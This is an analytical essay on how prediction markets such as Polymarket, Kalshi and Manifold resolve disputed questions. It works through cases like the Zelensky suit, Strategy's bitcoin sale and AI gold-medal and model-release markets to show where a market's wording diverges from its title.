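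There is good reason to think the resolution was wrong, but the claim that whales forced it comes from angry traders. CryptoSlate's headline overstates its evidence, which doesn't show that the late buyers voted. The order could earn only about $1,230, which makes it an odd way to profit from a captured vote. Anyone who planned to flip the outcome would have bought Yes while it was cheap. Somebody who paid 99.8 cents was more likely confident about how the vote was going.

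The NASCAR dispute of July 2025 concerned timing rather than a false outcome. One minute after Denny Hamlin won a race, a proposer posted answers for all 40 drivers, with a $750 bond on each. About 90 minutes later, just after the post-race inspection confirmed the win, other users disputed all 40. The voters unanimously chose "too early", and the proposer lost about $30,000 over a market worth $10,000. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute* notes that UMA's published rules called for an authoritative public source and didn't mention waiting for inspections.

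Domer, a veteran trader, alleges that a small circle of regulars now dominates UMA's votes, that their interests often coincide with those of the disputers, and that the other voters "did as they were told". One would expect a unanimous vote if that were true, but also if voters simply thought that a result isn't final before the inspection. Either way, the money came from bonds rather than shares, so a test based on open interest would have missed it. An AI market with many possible answers, such as one with a contract for each laboratory that might top a leaderboard, could accumulate bonds in the same way.

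### Matching the stake to the market

Liu and colleagues propose a system in which voters who back a false answer lose their stake even if they win the vote. After a challenge, their protocol uses the market's open interest to estimate the largest possible gain, and voters must commit a total stake of *π*/*α* to that particular market before the vote can go ahead. If the Tarn market had $2 million in open interest, voters would have to commit about $3.1 million.

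The market pays out as soon as the vote is decided, but the stake behind the result stays locked (for 48 hours in the simulations). During that time, anyone can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds that voters backed a false answer, the protocol slashes (confiscates) their stake and uses it to compensate the traders they harmed, but the payout stands. In the Tarn example, an attacker with 65 percent of the $3.1 million would risk $2 million to win at most $2 million. UMA instead relies on a falling token price to punish the attacker, which does not compensate anyone.

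The protocol lets voters use the same stake for several markets, within a limit. It divides each market's requirement among that market's voters in proportion to their commitments, and a voter's shares of these requirements can't add up to more than the voter's total stake. For example, a voter with $1 million who was the only voter committed to two markets, each requiring $600,000, would have shares totaling $1.2 million, so the protocol would have to postpone one of the votes. Liu and colleagues prove that under these rules no group of voters can profit from false outcomes in one market or several.

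Voters also need a reason to take part, since checking an answer takes time and risking a larger stake makes voting less attractive. The protocol therefore offers a fixed reward for each market, which voters share in proportion to their stake. To estimate how large the reward should be, Liu and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations per market at each of three average costs of checking an answer: 20 cents for an AI-assisted search, $1 for about five minutes of a person's time and $4 for about twenty. For 99 percent of the markets that had enough stake, a reward of about $20, $120 or $480 was enough at the three costs respectively. A single forfeited $750 bond would cover any of these rewards. The 24 markets without enough stake would go directly to the reviewer.

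The rewards are so low partly because one or a few large holders can often supply all the stake a market needs. The proposal therefore doesn't spread power more widely than UMA does. Its security comes from the threat of review. The proof assumes that somebody appeals every false result in time, that the reviewer always judges correctly, and that voters check the evidence themselves instead of copying a large holder.

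A further assumption is that every market has a well-defined correct answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of Polymarket's most controversial markets lacked one, including those on Zelensky's suit and on a Bitcoin sale by the company Strategy. They write that there is no objective standard for slashing anyone in such cases. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) raises a related objection to UMA itself, which is that voters have no particular reason to converge on the correct answer when the rules don't point to one, and that an appeal to fairness doesn't help if the parties disagree about what is fair.

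Tarn's criteria rule out access by invitation, so a reviewer could confidently slash anyone who counted the preview for 300 testers as a release. If the criteria had only required Tarn to "release" the model, an honest voter could lose an entire stake for a reasonable reading of one word. That voter would be sensible to stay out of the market or to vote the way the reviewer seemed likely to decide.

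## Judging a dispute about the wording

Two traders can agree on every fact about Tarn's preview and still disagree about whether it was a "release". Several of the largest disputes on prediction markets are about wording in this way. Anyone judging one has to distinguish the outcome the written rules support from the outcome the resolver will probably choose. A trader can make money by predicting only the resolver's choice, but someone who uses the price as a forecast needs to know both outcomes.

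### An order of reading

It helps to read a contested market's text in a fixed order, using each part only to settle what the earlier parts leave open.

1. The criteria. What has to happen for Yes, how do the rules define it, and what do they exclude? Polymarket's criteria usually end by sending every other case to No, so Yes needs evidence and No doesn't.
2. The named source. Some criteria rank one source above another, for example a company's own statements above press reports.
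3. The dates. A deadline can apply to the event, to the publication of evidence about it, or to both.
4. Clarifications, each with its timestamp. Traders and proposers could only follow the rules as they stood at the time, which is why Nechepurenko matches every proposal to the version of the rules in force just before it.
5. Precedent, meaning how the same resolver has ruled on the same words. It helps to predict a vote, but it binds nobody unless the criteria make it binding.
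6. The title. At most it can tip the balance between two readings that survive everything else.

### Zelensky's suit

Polymarket had a market on whether the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. On June 24, Zelensky, who usually dresses in military style, came to a NATO event in a jacket and trousers. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* (2025) describes them as apparently cut from the same fabric and less traditional in shape than classic Western tailoring.

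Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces the market's criteria. A Yes resolution required authentic photographs or video of Zelensky "wearing a suit", both "taken and released" between May 22 and June 30. The resolution source was a consensus of credible reporting. The dispute was entirely about the word "suit", which the criteria didn't define. Nobody disputed the pictures or their dates.

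The best argument for Yes relies on the named source. Omelchenko reports in *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet* that several major news outlets had described Zelenskyy as wearing a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that a menswear expert also told Wired the outfit met "the technical definition".

The same expert added that "most people would not think of that as a suit", which supports No. Precedent also supports No, because UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. According to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, the earlier market had the same wording except for the dates. That market had only $2 million in volume, but anyone who had studied the ruling had a good reason to buy No in the later one.

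UMA's voters chose No. The Defiant writes that the market had first "resolved" to Yes on July 1, although under UMA's procedure that would have been a proposal, not a payout. The final answer came after nine days and several disputes. By then the volume had reached $242 million. About $138 million of that, more than 57 percent, was traded in the last six days, when traders could only be betting on how the voters would decide.

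Taken in order, the text slightly favours Yes, because the named source ranks above precedent and much of the reporting used the word "suit". But news reports are much better evidence that a man attended a summit than that his outfit counts as a suit, because a reporter who uses the word in passing isn't deciding how to define it. Either resolution could be defended, and the ruling in May made No the better prediction.

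### Cardi B on two platforms

Kalshi defined its contested word but still had no clear answer. In February 2026, the rapper Cardi B appeared briefly in Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show. She danced and mouthed lyrics alongside other entertainers, but had no microphone and did not audibly sing. According to the law firm Steptoe, trading volume was about $47.3 million in Kalshi's market on who would perform and more than $10 million in a similar one on Polymarket.

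Kalshi's rules excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments". This strongly supports No because there was no sign that she had sung or played anything. A trader holding Yes could reply that a person mouthing lyrics may also be singing them, and that a microphone determines only whether the audience hears the singing.

Kalshi concluded that it could not tell whether she had sung. It invoked a clause that gives it sole discretion over ambiguities its rules don't address, froze trading, and settled at the last traded price, paying 26 cents for each Yes contract and 74 cents for each No contract. Polymarket resolved its market to Yes, reasoning that her live appearance counted as a performance under its rules.

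The two platforms could both have been right if their rules differed enough. Kalshi's decision to settle at the last price is harder to defend as a reading of its rules. Those rules excluded dancing without singing, so the remaining doubt was whether the performer sang, and a market that requires evidence for Yes can treat missing evidence as No. The last price was also an odd basis for settlement because it reflected traders' guesses about how Kalshi would rule.

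The Polymarket and Kalshi contracts were not on the same event, so a trader could not reliably hedge one with the other. Had the event been the same, a Yes on one platform and a No on the other would have paid $1 in total. Instead, a Yes on Polymarket and a No on Kalshi paid $1.74, and the reverse combination paid 26 cents.

One Kalshi trader who had bet on Yes complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator, and asked for about $3,700. The CFTC distanced itself from the dispute, saying it does not write or dictate the platforms' rulebooks.

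### A "permanent" peace with Iran

In the Iran dispute of June 2026, the contract's definition was looser than its title. Traders had bet more than $345 million on whether and when the United States and Iran would make peace, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). The total covered several contracts with different deadlines. The contract at the centre of the dispute, on a "permanent peace deal" by June 15, had a volume of more than $120 million by June 17.

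The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) quotes the disputed clause, which required the agreement to indicate explicitly that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or otherwise clearly signal a lasting end to them. Manifold's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by June 30?*, a play-money copy of the market, reproduces more of the rules, including a separate provision that excluded "explicitly temporary" agreements.

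Just before the deadline, President Trump wrote that the deal with Iran was "now complete". Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed that the two countries had finalised a memorandum of understanding.

The best argument for Yes depends on the word "or", because an agreement that declares hostilities over satisfies the first half of the clause even if it promises nothing about the future. The Trump administration said that the memorandum had ended the conflict, and both governments had confirmed that an agreement existed. Someone who starts from the title would look for a promise of permanence, but under the definition that is only one of several ways to qualify.

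There was also a good argument for No. Critics pointed out that the memorandum included a 60-day ceasefire and left Iran's nuclear programme and the sanctions to further talks. If the end of hostilities itself lapsed after 60 days, the agreement was explicitly temporary and the exclusion should have ruled out Yes. If the 60 days were only a timetable for the talks, Yes was the better reading. Officials' descriptions of the memorandum can't settle this, because the answer depends on its terms.

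Two other arguments for No were weaker. According to the news site gmt8press, some objectors noted that the two sides had signed nothing. But the criteria required them to "agree", and Polymarket ran separate markets on whether they would sign. The other argument relied on Trump's remark to reporters on June 17, "If I don't like it, we'll go back to shooting at them." He said this after the deadline, and a threat to break an agreement doesn't make its terms temporary.

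An early listing on Struct, when the June 15 contract had a volume of $36.1 million, shows Yes at 16 cents, implying roughly a 16 percent chance. Somebody proposed Yes on the evening of Sunday, June 14, and others quickly challenged it. By June 17, with voting still open, more than 99 percent of the voting power cast had gone to Yes. A later listing on Struct, when the volume was $144 million, shows Yes at 100 percent, so the contract almost certainly resolved to Yes.

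That near-unanimous vote doesn't show that the wording was clear, because UMA's voters lose money when they end up in the minority. Even if they applied the definition correctly, this would be a criteria mismatch, because someone who read only the title would have concluded that the two countries had made permanent peace, two days before one of their presidents talked about resuming the bombing.

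### Strategy's bitcoin sale

The dispute over Strategy involved few difficult words. Polymarket had a market on whether the company, formerly called MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. Strategy is known for its large bitcoin holdings, which its founder, Michael Saylor, had promised never to sell. On June 1, it disclosed in a Form 8-K, a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that it had sold 32 bitcoins for $2.5 million between May 26 and May 31.

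DeFi Rate quotes the criteria, under which the market would resolve to Yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" on that date, and otherwise to No. The primary sources were information from the company and on-chain data (the public record of bitcoin transfers), and the secondary source was a consensus of credible reporting.

The price of the May 31 contract followed the dispute closely. Accrue's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by ___ ?* shows Yes at 8.4 percent earlier in trading, with the June 30 contract at 57.8 percent. Within hours of the filing, Yes for May 31 rose to 81 percent. Polymarket then posted a clarification, and the price collapsed. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) reported a price of 12 cents during the dispute, and DeFi Rate reported one below 1 cent. The market resolved to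 No on June 3, after a token vote.

Reported volume ranges from $60 million to $175 million, partly because some reports count the whole series of deadlines. Coin Insider reports $145.1 million for the May contract but puts the amount in dispute at about $14 million.

The case for Yes is that the verb was "sells", the sale took place before the deadline, and the primary source confirmed it. The criteria didn't require anyone to learn of the sale by May 31. Polymarket knew how to write such a requirement, because its rules for the Zelensky market a year earlier required images "taken and released" within the market's dates. Its rules for a related market also counted the company's bitcoin holdings only once the company or Saylor "officially announces" them.

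The best argument for No is that a market has to stop accepting evidence at some point. Otherwise a company could reveal a May sale in August, long after the market had paid out. When the deadline passed, none of the sources had confirmed a sale. One trader had noticed some $30 million of the company's bitcoin moving to a wallet at the exchange Coinbase, but a transfer isn't necessarily a sale. Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) reports that somebody had proposed No before anyone noticed the filing. No was a reasonable answer given the evidence that proposer had.

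The criteria set no cutoff for evidence. It could have been the deadline, the first proposal or the end of the dispute. The lack of a cutoff is no reason to adopt the strictest one, especially when the company's own filing appeared the day after the deadline and before any resolution was final. Yes was the better answer under the original text. The contracts for June 30 and December 31 resolved to Yes without a dispute, but this doesn't support either side because the sale and its disclosure both came before those deadlines.

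Polymarket's clarification decided the matter in practice. In it, Polymarket stated that none of the listed sources had "confirmed that MicroStrategy sold Bitcoin within the market's timeframe". If "within the market's timeframe" refers to the sale, that statement was wrong, because the filing had confirmed a sale in that period. The next sentence made clear that the confirmation itself had to fall within the timeframe: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify."

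If the clarification counts as part of the criteria, No is correct. But under Polymarket's documentation, clarifications can't change a question's "fundamental intent". If this one turned a market about a sale into one about a disclosure, it exceeded that limit and the resolution was wrong. The trader willo2, who reported losing $500,000, had reread the rules and the filing before buying most of the position. That was a sound way to judge what the rules supported, but not to predict what Polymarket would add.

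Two other traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued on July 3. The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026) reports that they filed in the Supreme Court of the State of New York, a trial court despite its name, under index number 158389/2026. The defendants include the two companies behind Polymarket, its chief executive Shayne Coplan and its marketing chief Matthew Modabber. The plaintiffs allege breach of contract, deceptive practices and false advertising. They want the dollar per share that a Yes resolution would have paid, plus further damages and an injunction.

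The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) quotes the traders' central complaint, that Polymarket imposed "a confirmation-by-deadline requirement after the fact". No ruling appears to have been reported as of early December 2026. The suit therefore shows what the losing side of the market argues, but doesn't yet establish whether a platform may lawfully add such a condition.

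### When a clarification arrives

Most markets never receive a clarification. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications from question creators among the 185,550 questions set up by the end of November 2025, so at most 0.8 percent of questions had one. Anyone can post an update to a question on the blockchain, but according to a note in the contract's code, users should consider those from the question's creator.

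Nechepurenko then compared the time of each clarification with the history of oracle requests for the same question. This produced 1,711 links between clarifications and requests. There are more links than clarifications because a question that has been reset has more than one request. In 1,426 of the links, or 83 percent, the clarification came after the request and before the first proposal.

The 1,426 clarifications don't show that Polymarket normally settled the rules in good time. Polymarket sends the request when it creates the market, so the interval covers nearly the whole period of trading. It can also include time after the event, and Nechepurenko has no data on when the events took place. The count would include both a clarification from a market's first week and one posted an hour after the decisive news, provided nobody had yet proposed an answer.

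The category is not very informative, as the Strategy clarification shows. If Protos has the sequence right, that clarification came after the first proposal and would have fallen outside the 83 percent. If the proposer had waited another day, the same clarification, posted at the same time, would have been counted in it. The other 285 links can't all be counted as late either, because some may pair an early clarification with a later replacement request.

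How a clarification affects traders depends on how much they know when it arrives. Suppose that in May a trader asks whether an invitation-only preview of Tarn 5 would count as a release, and Polymarket answers that it wouldn't. This repairs the question before anyone knows whether there will be a preview. The price of Yes may slip by a few cents, and anyone who dislikes the new reading can sell at a small loss. If Polymarket instead posts the same answer on July 1, after the preview and the deadline, it is in effect issuing a ruling that moves the full dollar from one side to the other.

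Polymarket can't always clarify the wording early, because some gaps show up only when something odd happens. If it doesn't clarify, UMA's largest voters fill the gap with their own reading, and some of them may have bets on the answer. A late clarification can protect traders from those voters, as Polymarket's statement did in the market on Trump and Xi Jinping, but it also makes traders depend on the platform.

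It also matters whether a clarification chooses between meanings the original words allow or adds a condition they don't contain. "An invitation-only preview is not a release" interprets a word in the rules, while "Confirmation must arrive by the deadline" adds a requirement, at least when the rules mention only a sale. The two are sometimes hard to tell apart, and Polymarket makes that judgment itself when it posts the text. Traders who disagree can appeal to UMA's voters, but the fall in Yes from 81 percent suggests most traders expected the voters to follow the clarification.

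MyToken reports that in the Strategy case, Polymarket gave notice that it would issue any necessary clarification by 1 p.m. Eastern time on June 1, and that otherwise the market would proceed to settlement. Traders who saw the notice knew that the rules might change within hours, so during that time the price partly reflected what they expected Polymarket to say.

### The same faults in AI questions

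Everyday words such as "suit" and "perform" cause little trouble in conversation because people seldom need to know exactly what they cover. When an event is borderline, whoever resolves a market does need to know. In AI markets, "released" is especially prone to dispute. Tarn could offer its model to paying subscribers, to software developers, to residents of one country or to anyone who downloads it, and a journalist might call any of these a release. "Best" and "open" have similar problems. A definition helps, but the dispute often just shifts to a narrower question, as it did when Kalshi had to establish whether somebody was singing.

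In the Strategy market, an event was confused with its publication, and the word "achieves" can lead to the same mistake. Suppose a market asks whether a Tarn model "achieves" 90 percent on a test by June 30. The company runs the test on June 28, gets 91 percent, and publishes the result on July 3. On a plain reading, the model achieved the score in time, but under the reasoning in Polymarket's clarification it didn't, because the result was published after the deadline.

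The difference can be large even if nobody disputes anything. If the model has a 60 percent chance of reaching the score by the deadline, and Tarn has a 70 percent chance of publishing a success in time, the chance of a published success is 42 percent. A trader who believes that the event itself counts should pay up to 60 cents for a share, while a trader who has the same view of Tarn's technology but believes that publication counts should pay only up to 42. Tarn might also publish a score of 91 percent on June 28 and withdraw it in July after finding a mistake in the scoring. In that case, Tarn would have published a success on time even though the model never reached the score.

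"Announces" avoids part of this problem, because the publication is the event. A market on whether Tarn "announces" a new model could properly resolve to Yes on June 29 even if nobody can use the model until August. But the word is harder to apply when the source is a consensus of reports. For example, a market might cover whether Tarn will announce that it has built artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Tarn's chief executive then says on a podcast that Tarn 5 is "basically there". Some outlets report an announcement and others a boast, while a dozen more copy one of the early stories. Every report agrees on the quotation, but there is no consensus on whether it was an announcement.

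## Checking whether an AI question measures what its title says

A market can resolve without a dispute and still mislead readers about AI if its title and criteria describe different events. The clearest example comes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for secondary-school students. Several markets on whether an AI would win gold there had nearly identical titles but did not all resolve the same way.

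### Who had to confirm the gold medal

The best-known of these markets, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, grew out of a disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two prominent researchers on the dangers of AI. In February 2022 Christiano put the chance that an AI would get gold by the 2025 Olympiad at 8 percent, while Yudkowsky put it at at least 16 percent. The market would resolve to Yes if "either Eliezer or Paul" acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

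The two men took some of their terms from the IMO Grand Challenge, a project that invited researchers to build an AI that could win gold. It required them to publish the AI as open source before the first day of the Olympiad. Yudkowsky called this condition a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a prediction count as false even though the technology existed, and said his own forecast was about the technology.

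Polymarket's "AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?" relied directly on the Grand Challenge. Struct reproduces the criteria, under which the market would resolve to Yes if "any AI gets a gold medal" by the end of the year. The criteria list two resolution sources, the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize (a competition for mathematical AI funded by the trading firm XTX Markets). The market would resolve to Yes if either source "demonstrates that an AI has won the challenge/prize" in time. It had 929 traders and about $1 million in volume.

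Kalshi's market *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* named almost the same judges: the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets. In spring 2025, its volume was $88,019 and a Yes contract cost 30 cents.

In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, one trader noted that the price was 30 percent on real-money markets and 70 percent on Manifold. Another replied that the money markets were "probably about an open source AI getting gold". If so, the prices didn't conflict, because someone could think that some AI would probably win gold but an open-source one probably wouldn't. Manifold's use of play money may also explain some of the gap.

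The market they were discussing had the most precise rules of the group. The AI had to work on the 2025 problems without having seen them before, without internet access, and within the students' time limits (two sessions of four and a half hours). Reliable publications had to report the result within a month of the contest. The rules did not require the AI to receive a medal or a prize.

### The results of July 2025

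Google DeepMind (2025) announced in July that an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think system had solved five of the six problems perfectly, earning 35 of 42 points. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the solutions by the criteria they use for students. Dawn (2025) quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming "a gold medal score". About a tenth of the human contestants won gold.

OpenAI reported 35 points as well. In its announcement, which the blogger Willison reproduces, OpenAI described the system as an experimental research model and said it didn't plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

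Most readers would have said that an AI had now won gold at the Olympiad, but neither result met Polymarket's criteria. Neither company had met the Grand Challenge's requirement to publish its system before the contest, and neither named source appears to have declared a winner.

No was the better reading of the criteria, so this is a criteria mismatch and not a wrong resolution. A trader holding Yes could have argued that a win in the challenge or the prize is enough for Yes but isn't listed as the only way, and that the opening sentence of the criteria requires only a gold medal. But the Olympiad gives its medals to students, and Google DeepMind claimed only "gold-medal level performance". The criteria also name the two projects as the resolution source, so a confirmation from the Olympiad's president did not come from a named source.

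In the last recorded trades, a No share cost 99.9 cents, so the market almost certainly resolved to No. Nobody seems to have reported a dispute over it.

Manifold's main market, by contrast, almost certainly resolved to Yes. The price of Yes was 45 percent just before the Olympiad and reached 93 percent after OpenAI's announcement, but the market did not resolve until December 9, nearly five months after the scores became public in July. One trader had foreseen a problem with relying on the word of Yudkowsky and Christiano. Either might concede that the prediction had come true "at least in spirit" while insisting that the letter of the bet had not been met, and Manifold would then have had to decide whether that counted as an acknowledgment.

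Christiano had already settled another doubt about the market. Early in 2025, a trader called AdamK argued that a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems if it had never seen them. Eric Neyman pointed out that the description required an AI "built before the IMO" in question, and bought 10,000 mana (Manifold's play money) of No. Christiano then wrote, months before the contest, that only the 2025 Olympiad should count.

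Two smaller markets show how much the resolution depended on the conditions and on who applied them. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* required an AI to "win Gold in that particular Olympiad Competition", which is about as strict as Polymarket's opening sentence. It resolved to Yes for mathematics, and no outside project had to certify the win.

Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) added the condition that some members of the public could use the model before the contest. Its creator resolved it to No on July 29, citing tests by the evaluation site MathArena in which no public model came close to gold. A trader objected that a new paper had obtained solutions from an existing model. The creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled its answers repeatedly, and that people who already know the solutions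 can steer a model towards them. The creator offered to refund Yes bettors twice their lost winnings if the same prompts led the same models to gold or close to it in 2026. The two disagreed about what counts as the model's own work, but the dispute stayed in the comments.

| Market | Needed for Yes | Who or what confirms it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, main market | Gold by an AI built before the contest | Yudkowsky or Christiano | Almost certainly Yes |
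| Manifold, list of Olympiads | An AI wins gold | The market's creator | Yes |
| Manifold, public models | Gold by a model some of the public could use | The market's creator | No |
| Polymarket, as given by Struct | An AI gets a gold medal | Grand Challenge or AIMO Prize | Almost certainly No |

A reader might not have learned much from any of these markets about how fast AI was improving, however they resolved. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. The gold medal therefore depended partly on which problems the organisers chose. In 2022, Christiano had also separately given a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these Olympiads. A market on that forecast would have measured new ability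 better, and the July 2025 results would not have met its condition.

### The same wording in 2026

In November 2025, four months after the results, Polymarket opened *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, with the same two sources and, apart from the dates, the same wording as the earlier market.

Traders at first expected a Yes. The market tracker Orrery showed Yes at 78 cents in April 2026, and Struct lists trades in April and May at roughly 57 to 82 cents. In June, Struct showed 82 cents.

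Then the AI systems improved on their 2025 scores. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on the problems of the July 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. The companies received the problems after the students took the exam, and according to Xiaohongshu, the Olympiad's organisers graded the solutions. By August, Yes on Polymarket had fallen to between 15 and 22 percent.

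The price of "AI wins IMO gold medal" fell by about 60 points after AI systems had scored full marks. The most likely explanation is that traders had expected a loose reading of the rules, and lost confidence in it when the market did not resolve after these excellent results. But the market's total volume was only about $6,000 in June and $10,014 in August, so a few hundred dollars could have moved the price a long way. The market runs until December 31, and one of the sources could still announce a winner.

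A newspaper that quoted the August price as the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard in 2026 would have called this improbable after it had already happened. A reader could have caught the error by checking what each of the two named sources requires before it declares a winner.

### Testing a new model on last year's problems

In *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, qumeric (2022) asked Metaculus forecasters a similar question about the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Metaculus resolved the question as of February 3, 2025, nearly ten months before the community's estimate of November 28.

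The contest takes place in the summer, so no AI can have won a medal there in February. In the argument on Manifold, AdamK described Metaculus's criteria for the informatics Olympiad as allowing a new model to be tested on the most recent contest, as long as it had not seen the questions. If the comment refers to this question, a laboratory could have met the criteria at any time of year by running a new model on the 2024 problems, and the February date would be the date of a successful test.

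Christiano had ruled this out for mathematics, so the same achievement could count as gold in informatics but not in mathematics. The titles didn't show this difference. Allowing old problems gives an answer sooner, but somebody has to establish that the model never saw the published solutions, which is hard for outsiders to check. Requiring a new contest removes most of that doubt but delays the answer by up to a year.

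Metaculus also lists separate questions on when an open-source AI and a publicly available language model will win gold in mathematics. After the 2025 results, forecasters' median dates were in August 2026 for the open-source AI and July 2026 for the publicly available model. These questions are more relevant to a reader who cares about what the public can use than the headline about a laboratory's experimental system.

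### When a model counts as released

Polymarket uses nearly the same text for many of its markets on new AI models. A model must be "launched and publicly accessible", and the company must publicly announce that the general public has access. A closed beta doesn't count, but an open beta and "open rolling waitlist signups" do. A market can therefore resolve to Yes while most people can only join a waiting list. Tarn's criteria exclude waiting lists, so such a launch would count as a release on Polymarket but not in the Tarn market.

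In the market on OpenAI's GPT-5 that Struct reproduces, a product counted if it was explicitly named GPT-5 or "recognized as a successor to GPT-4". A model called ChatGPT-5o would have counted, but one called GPT-4.5 would not. The market paid out according to the release date in US Eastern time, so if OpenAI had launched the model at 10 p.m. in San Francisco, traders who had bet on the next day would have won.

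Polymarket applied the same template to Grok 5, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. ClearMarket, a site that rates the clarity of market rules, gives these rules a C on its page *Grok 5 released by December 31?* because they name several sources without specifying which prevails if they conflict. The grade may be a little harsh, since the rules call xAI's own information the "primary" source. But if xAI announced that everyone had access and journalists found that the model wouldn't load, the rules would not settle whether the announcement was enough.

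Polymarket changed several of these conditions in a later market on GPT-5.4. According to Struct, a model labelled GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 would also have resolved the market to Yes, since either would have been a successor to GPT-5.3, but a new flagship generation named GPT-6 would not have. If OpenAI had gone straight from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6, the market would have resolved to No despite a bigger advance than the one in its title. Small, cheap versions and specialised ones, such as a coding model, also counted.

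OpenAI also no longer had to announce the model, as long as the public had access to it and the company's website explicitly labelled it. This change covers quiet releases, but it also means that a stray label on the website could lead to a Yes resolution. The criteria therefore exclude labelling errors, placeholder text and version names that don't correspond to a model people can use. Yes last traded at 99.9 cents.

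Companies can choose names that nobody anticipated. In the Claude 5 market, Polymarket expected Anthropic to keep numbering its models as before. BetaPoly's *Claude 5 released by…?* (2025) shows the rules from the market's opening in August 2025. They used the familiar test, which required the model to be explicitly named Claude 5 or be "recognized as a successor to Claude 4", and UMA would settle any disagreement. The criteria don't specify who has to recognise the model as a successor.

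In May 2026, Polymarket's *Claude 5 released by…?* showed a 6 percent chance of a release by May 31, 18 percent by June 30 and 81 percent by September 30, with $3.6 million traded across all the deadlines. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Because "Fable" separates "Claude" from "5", a trader holding No could have argued that the model was not "explicitly named Claude 5". A trader holding Yes could also have cited the phrase about a successor.

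Traders had little doubt that the answer would be Yes. Struct's *Will Claude 5 be released by June 12 2026* lists Yes trades from 88 to 99.9 cents on a single day, ending at 99.9, and shows the much larger June 30 contract at 100 percent. The markets almost certainly resolved to Yes, and nobody seems to have reported a dispute. Markets on the release of a "Claude Mythos" model by June 9 also stood at 100 percent, although the product's name didn't contain "Mythos" either.

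On June 12, the day of the deadline, Anthropic suspended access to the model because of a US government directive. This shouldn't have affected the outcome, because the criteria required Anthropic to have made the model available by that date, and it had done so three days earlier. But a reader who took Yes to mean that people could use Claude 5 in mid-June would have been wrong.

Polymarket then wrote the unexpected names into its next markets. Struct's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers* (2026) reproduces rules that accept "Claude Fable 5", "Claude Mythos" and variants such as Mythos 1 or Mythos X. They exclude products labelled Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, even Opus 5.0, unless Anthropic or credible reporting confirms that the product is the model released on June 9. That is a good test for a market about restoring access because it identifies the model itself, whatever Anthropic calls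 it.

The rules in Struct's *Next Mythos class model released by August 31 2026* (2026) depend much more on what the company calls its model. A model qualifies if its official name includes "Mythos" or if Anthropic describes it as "Mythos-class" or similar. Traders can check this easily, but they are forecasting a marketing decision as well as a technical one. If Anthropic released a stronger model under a new class name, holders of Yes would probably lose.

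### Tests for artificial general intelligence

Nobody has the authority to decide when artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived, as a company does for its own product release, so a question about AGI has to use a substitute criterion.

A Metaculus question opened in 2020 required a single system to meet four requirements. The system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. It also had to reach fixed scores on an exam covering many academic subjects and on a set of programming problems. Forecasters were therefore predicting when a system would meet the last of the four. An AI could do most office work better than people, but the question would stay open if no robot it controlled could assemble the car.

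Requiring a system to pass several tests can also lower the probability that a question resolves Yes. If a system has an 80 percent chance of passing each of four tests by some date, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all four is about 41 percent. If the same ability decides all four results, the chance stays at 80 percent. A reader can't work out the forecast for any single test from the combined number.

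A market on whether a company will *announce* AGI does not use these tests. Its price depends on the company's willingness to use the word, which can change for commercial or legal reasons while the technology stays the same. Such a market could resolve Yes years before or after one that uses the tests, without either resolver making a mistake.

### Proofs of famous problems

Markets on mathematics have to specify whether "solved" refers to the day somebody posts a proof, the day others verify it, the day a journal publishes it or the day somebody collects a prize. These dates are far apart for two famous proofs that AI produced in the autumn of 2026. Markets on mathematics ought otherwise to be easier to resolve, because a proof is either valid or not.

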